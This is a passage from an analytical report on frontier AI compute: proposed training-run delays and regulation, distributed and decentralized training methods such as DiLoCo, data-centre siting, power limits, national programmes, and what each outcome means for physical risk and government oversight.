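A promise to delay a large pre-training run, like Anthropic's current postponement, would be easier for outsiders to check than the 60-to-90-day wait. Inspectors could look for a long training job at each site the company uses, but they would have to check the halls closely because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses only a small part of a flagship campus.

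Other plans put to Congress focus on developers or combine the two approaches. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft under which the government could block a model's release only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Because this test depends on possible harm, applying it requires no information about the campus. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the company and its models. Senator Mark Warner's July proposals cover both frontier models and data centers, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

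David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has criticised Amodei's campaign twice. In September he argued that AI companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). After the November plan, he accused its supporters of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to benefit the companies the rules are meant to control (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

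Sacks is right that Anthropic can slow itself down. It has adopted its own waiting period without any new law, but it is only 14 days long, as Michael Parekh noted in a commentary on the plan. The difference between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 fits the letter's argument that companies will do less alone than under a common rule. It also fits the less flattering explanation that Anthropic wants credit for caution without accepting all the drawbacks.

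Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair depends on details that Congress has not settled. Outside audits and resident evaluators cost a large company little but could be too expensive for a small one, so a low threshold for requiring them would protect the leaders from competition, while a high threshold would put the burden on the leaders themselves. The choice of evaluators also matters. Anthropic's draft bill would let a company pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence, which is difficult to guarantee. A public body funded by a fee on all large developers would answer this criticism better.

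## What could spread frontier compute over more places?

Frontier compute will probably spread to more very large campuses by the end of 2028, but the companies that own today's largest campuses will own most of the new ones too. Companies can already link distant campuses for a single training run, and the network costs little compared with the chips. The limited power available at any one site and inference, which does not need a giant campus, are stronger reasons to spread out.

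### Training one model at several campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips at distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute chips to a shared run. Frontier developers are mainly interested in distributed training.

The simplest way to train a model across sites is for copies at different sites to average their corrections after every step, as they would on a single campus. The line between the sites then has to carry a correction for every parameter at every step.

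Bandwidth is a bigger problem than distance. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters when a step lasts 23 seconds, but in the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model split between two cities, a line of one terabit per second took 16 seconds to carry each step's corrections. At 100 terabits per second, the same transfer takes 0.16 seconds. Two pairs of modern fibres can carry that much, going by the equipment assumed in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

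NVIDIA has tested this method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using 3,072 GPUs split between two data centers about 1,000 km apart. The run reached more than 96% of the speed of a single site, partly by sending data while the chips were still computing. The test used about a tenth of the chips needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days, so it doesn't show how well the method works at frontier scale.

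Smaller companies can now buy linked sites as a service. According to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026), WhiteFibre joins two data centers 83 km apart into one cluster over 12 strands of dark fibre, which is cable that the customer connects to its own equipment.

### Exchanging results less often

A developer can also reduce how much the sites need to send. Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. It works in rounds:

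1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting copy. It also takes account of the direction of earlier rounds, which gives better models than simply averaging the copies.
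6. Every site receives the updated model and begins the next round.

The table applies this to the trillion-parameter model, which takes 330,000 steps to train. The figures in the last column hold if the sites can spread each transfer evenly over the time until the next one.

| Method | Exchanges | Data sent each way per exchange | Total sent each way | Line speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per parameter | 330,000 | 2 terabytes | 660,000 terabytes | 700 Gbit/s |
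| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 3,300 | 2 terabytes | 6,600 terabytes | 7 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 3,300 | 0.5 terabytes | 1,650 terabytes | 1.7 Gbit/s |

In the original DiLoCo, the sites stopped training at the end of each round to exchange the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. It also cuts each value it sends to 4 bits.

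Streaming DiLoCo still makes fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) removes this wait by letting each group of chips train continuously and report its progress to a central program. The program collects a fragment of the model from whichever groups are ready, allows a short grace period for the others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that fails can rejoin later with a current copy of the model.

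*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces waiting by letting copies of the model differ slightly instead of matching them exactly after every round. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a 1,000 km fibre link and found that 5 bits per value were enough for a very small model. At that precision, one wavelength of light could carry an update for a trillion parameters in about six seconds, compared with 19 seconds at 16 bits. Nobody has yet measured how much precision a large language model needs late in training.

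### How much efficiency do these methods lose?

Merging copies of a model that have diverged during training produces a slightly worse model than keeping them identical. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one group of chips to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. On that estimate, a run split eight ways would need 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match an ordinary 10²⁶ FLOP run. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups suggests a factor of six, though nobody has tested that many.

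Google's newer results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that training with eight groups reached an average accuracy of 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training, and cut bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could.

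These experiments are small by frontier standards. In one of their larger runs, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²² FLOP. A 10²⁶ FLOP run uses more than 3,000 times as much compute. They also found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, so it may perform only slightly worse at frontier scale, but only a much larger run can confirm this.

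The method also tolerates chip failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time. Ordinary training reached 58% with a version Google already has, which continues with fewer chips after a failure. Douillard's announcement instead compares the 88% with 27%, the result for a version that stops completely at every failure.

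A company could get the same benefit by dividing the chips on one campus into eight groups. Decoupled training therefore makes it easier to spread compute over more places, but it doesn't give a company a strong reason to do so.

### Pooling chips over the internet

Some start-ups want to train large models on chips that many strangers contribute over ordinary internet connections. By the end of 2025, their largest pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute in the largest frontier runs. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found, did as much computing as about 2,300 H100s at 40% utilisation.

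The compute used in decentralized training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that decentralized projects would take five and a half years to match the largest frontier runs if both trends continued, and doubts that they will gather enough chips this decade. At the same growth rate, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the second half of 2027, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. But fast growth is easy from a tiny base, and a 90-day run of that size would need about 14 times Templar's capacity even with no loss of efficiency.

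### What Microsoft and Google do across sites

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across multiple data centers, according to DCD's *Training Gemini TPUs multiple data centers and risks of cosmic rays*, but did not disclose how many. Epoch AI reports that Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings.

Google now presents training across several sites as a way around the power limit. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, argue that moving data over fibre is far easier than moving electricity, so Google puts data centers near energy sources and pools their computing power. They say one "logical cluster" can contain up to a million of Google's latest training chips. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, say a single fast network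 can link up to 134,000 chips, and a separate network can join sites for very large runs. These figures are design limits, and Google has not published the size of any run it trained across sites.

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fibre network. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) attributes the move to training jobs outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said that developers need to train across regions but that nobody else had "run into that problem yet".

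The announcement came before Wisconsin's AI chips were running. Epoch AI estimates that the site had none in operation until 2026 and about 450,000 H100e by April of that year. With Atlanta's 769,000, the total is about 1.2 million, still less than Colossus 2 has on one campus. Microsoft built the link mainly for future use, but can also use it to move separate jobs to whichever site has free chips.

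### How far could a single run be spread?

Epoch AI's study of the power problem describes an extreme case in which a 10 GW training run is spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites in a ring. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, far more than any single campus could complete in 90 days today.

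The sites would exchange corrections at every step, without any of the savings from DiLoCo. The main calculation is short:

- Time to compute each step: 4.8 seconds
- Corrections for 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each: 1.15 petabits
- Time to send them at 6 petabits per second: 0.19 seconds
- Delay around the ring: 0.02 seconds

The exchange would therefore take about 0.22 seconds, adding less than 5% to the training time even if no computing happened meanwhile.

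Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, even though a connection of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers $150 billion. The network estimate may be too low. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Even $10 billion would be only about 4% of the cost of the buildings and servers.

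It is less certain that anyone will need 10 GW for one run than that such a run would work. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projected that the largest runs would need 4–16 GW by 2030. If frontier models can keep improving with runs near 10²⁶ FLOP, as Jared Kaplan thinks possible, a developer could fit each run on one site and use its network for other things.

### Inference can go almost anywhere

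Inference is probably the strongest force for spreading compute, because one copy of a model can serve customers without exchanging data with other copies. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, so it fits in one rack at Fairwater, which has 14 terabytes of shared memory and needs about 140 kilowatts. A 10-megawatt site could power around 70 such racks. Epoch AI estimates that inference already used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

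Most requests to AI models can be served wherever power is cheap and chips are available, because distance adds little delay. Serving someone 5,000 km away adds about 50 milliseconds to a reply that often takes several seconds to generate. The exceptions are voice conversations and robots, which need faster responses, and customers who must keep their data in a particular country. Koley and Singh expect Google to use its network to send requests to spare chips at distant sites.

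Sites built for inference could also add to training capacity. Customer demand falls at night, leaving chips idle. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a training run that always had four groups of chips and could use up to 12 more groups part of the time. With their method, the run finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

However, companies can also run inference at large campuses, as Amazon does at New Carlisle. A large campus saves as much on power deals and staff when its chips run inference as when they train models. Inference makes smaller sites possible, but whether companies build them depends on the price of power.

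### Grid limits and local opposition

A utility can often supply several hundred megawatts from its existing system but would need new plants and lines to supply several gigawatts. John Ketchum, chief executive of the energy company NextEra, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would take work. Even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry 6–7 GW over long distances.

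Epoch AI cites an estimate that existing American grids could supply another 76 GW to data centers that agreed to reduce their demand for 22 hours a year. That is roughly three times the power needed by all the chips installed worldwide in the first eleven months of 2026. The spare capacity is spread across many places, so using it would favour sites of a few hundred megawatts. A company with linked sites could move work elsewhere during those hours.

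These limits already affect the equipment market. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join AI clusters across regions, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026).

Local opposition has a less predictable effect. After the November 2026 elections, DCD's *Local data center moratoria, limits, and restrictions voted in across the US* (2026) reported new restrictions in many places. A moratorium, or temporary ban, pushes a project into another county without making it smaller. Moratoria may even favour large sites. If one community in five refuses, a company that wants ten small campuses has to approach about 12 or 13 communities, while a company that wants one large campus usually has to approach only one or two. Expanding an existing campus can avoid some of these fights, unless its neighbours oppose further growth.

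### National and regional programmes

Governments want AI compute on their own territory for economic and security reasons. The table shows some of the largest sites outside the United States on Epoch AI's mid-2026 list. The projections may have changed since then, especially for the UAE after Iran's threats.

| Site | Country | Chip owner | Main user | AI compute by mid-2026 (H100e) | Projection (H100e) |
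|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42 | OpenAI | 0 | 2,000,000 in January 2028 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Not listed | Not listed | 280,000 | 490,000 in October 2026 |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 32,000 | 470,000 in September 2027 |
| Zhangbei | China | Alibaba | Alibaba | 130,000 | None listed |
| Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | Not listed | 84,000 | None listed |

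These projects would spread compute geographically more than they would spread control of it. American companies will use Stargate UAE and Sines, and an American company owns the chips at Batam. Even if every projection in the table came true, the five sites would have about 3.2 million H100e, roughly two-thirds of what the five largest American campuses already had in late November 2026.

The European Union plans 19 "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100e each and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each, according to *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025). At those sizes, all 24 together would have slightly less compute than Stargate Abilene. The gigafactories could turn out larger, since a €20 billion fund is meant to cover only a third of their cost. That implies an average of about €12 billion each, while 100,000 H100e cost about $3 billion at Abilene's prices.

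Sieker mainly objects that Europe may not have enough customers to use the gigafactories' full capacity. Only frontier developers need that much computing for themselves, and Sieker counts only Mistral as a leading European developer. The gigafactories would then have to serve many smaller companies and universities, which could help Europe's economy but would do little to spread frontier training.

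The strikes of 2026 could spread frontier compute or concentrate it further. The UAE now wants to divide its planned campus among several sites, which would spread compute within the country. But a company worried about drones could build in Texas instead of the Gulf, which would put even more of the world's frontier compute in the United States.

### Data centers in orbit

Orbital data centers are still experiments and proposals, and none of the sites on Epoch AI's mid-2026 list is in space. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which aims to launch two prototype satellites carrying TPUs by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

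Supporters of orbital data centres point out that a satellite can get almost constant sunlight without a grid connection or a local permit. The difficulty is how large the satellites would have to be. Matching the 824 MW of IT power at Stargate Abilene would take about 2.4 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. The satellites would also need about a square kilometre of room-temperature radiators, even if both sides radiated perfectly, because there is no air or water in orbit to carry heat away. Google estimated that launch prices might fall far enough to make orbital data centres competitive by the mid-2030s, so orbit is unlikely to hold a noticeable share of frontier compute by 2028.

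### What keeps compute together

The cost of the network is a weak reason to keep training on one campus. A stronger reason is that a large site saves on contracts, permits and staff, while linked sites also need permits for the cables between them. Each link can also fail, and engineers have to coordinate schedules and saved copies of the model across all the sites.

A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because any method that works over long distances also works on one campus, but the reverse isn't true. If a company spread its chips over small sites and the next good method needed constant communication between them, those sites would be unsuitable. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and to link them only when no single site is big enough.

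The projects under construction fit that prediction. Companies have already ordered turbines, signed power contracts and built halls for campuses of one to two gigawatts. They are unlikely to abandon these campuses for smaller sites, even if smaller sites would suit a company starting today better.

### Which outcome is most likely by 2028?

Compute could spread in three ways: to more large campuses with the same owners, to more owners, or to many small sites. The evidence favours more large campuses with the same owners. Two campuses have more than a million H100e today. By the end of 2028, Epoch AI's projections would bring the number to about ten:

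- the existing campuses at Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and New Carlisle
- Fairwater Wisconsin, Hyperion, Goodnight and QTS Cedar Rapids
- Google's campus at Fort Wayne, Indiana, with 1.4 million
- an expansion at Abilene with 1.5 million, where Microsoft will own the chips
- Stargate UAE

Only Stargate UAE clearly adds a new owner of giant campuses. OpenAI, which depended heavily on Abilene in 2026, has seven other Stargate sites on Epoch AI's list.

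Other owners are growing too, but at smaller sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents chips to Anthropic, should have 470,000 H100e at its Lake Mariner site in New York State by March 2027. CoreWeave's Helios site in Texas, which Microsoft uses, should have about as much in 2028. These companies could take a larger share of the market and still have far less compute than the hyperscalers.

If the projections hold, the five largest campuses' share of the world's AI compute should fall slightly. In the table, the world's compute is assumed to grow 2- to 2.6-fold a year.

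| | Late November 2026 | End of May 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest campuses | 4.85 million H100e | 12.6 million H100e |
| World compute operating | 39 million H100e | 110–163 million H100e |
| Share at the five largest | 12.5% | 8–11% |

The forecast stops in May 2028 because companies have not yet started building some of the sites that will open later that year. The share could still hold steady if an owner expands an existing campus faster than expected, and delays would lower it. A sharp fall would require companies to stop building gigawatt campuses, and there is little sign of that.

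### What each outcome would mean for risk and oversight

| Outcome | Physical risk | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| More large campuses, same owners | Each developer depends less on one place | More sites to visit, but the same few companies to question |
| More owners | One company's failure matters less, but weaker owners may protect sites less well | More companies to question, some of them under foreign law |
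| Many small sites | Losing one site hardly matters | Site visits become impractical, so officials need records from developers and chip sellers |

Building more campuses does not spread compute over more places if they are in the same city. The two campuses at Abilene, Texas, would together have about 2.5 million H100e, exposed to the same storms and dependent on the same regional grid.

Linking two campuses can make stoppages more common, because if they train in step, a failure at either one interrupts the run. With decoupled training, where each campus trains its own copy of the model, the surviving campus would continue and the run would slow down instead of stopping. The central program that merges the copies would need a backup at another site.

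Inspectors could not see the full size of a distributed run from any single site. At one of 23 linked campuses, they would see a large training job but only about a twenty-third of its computing. Officials would have to add up the work across sites, most easily by asking the developer and checking its answers at each campus. A reporting rule should therefore count all the computing used for a run, wherever it takes place. The cluster definition that BIS proposed in 2024 partly took this approach.

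Training over the internet would be harder to oversee because no single company controls the chips. Epoch AI concludes that rules that rely on monitoring big data centers can therefore reach only models above a certain size, since smaller ones could be trained over the internet instead. Through 2028, the most capable models should still be above that size, provided that the leading developers keep a large advantage in compute.
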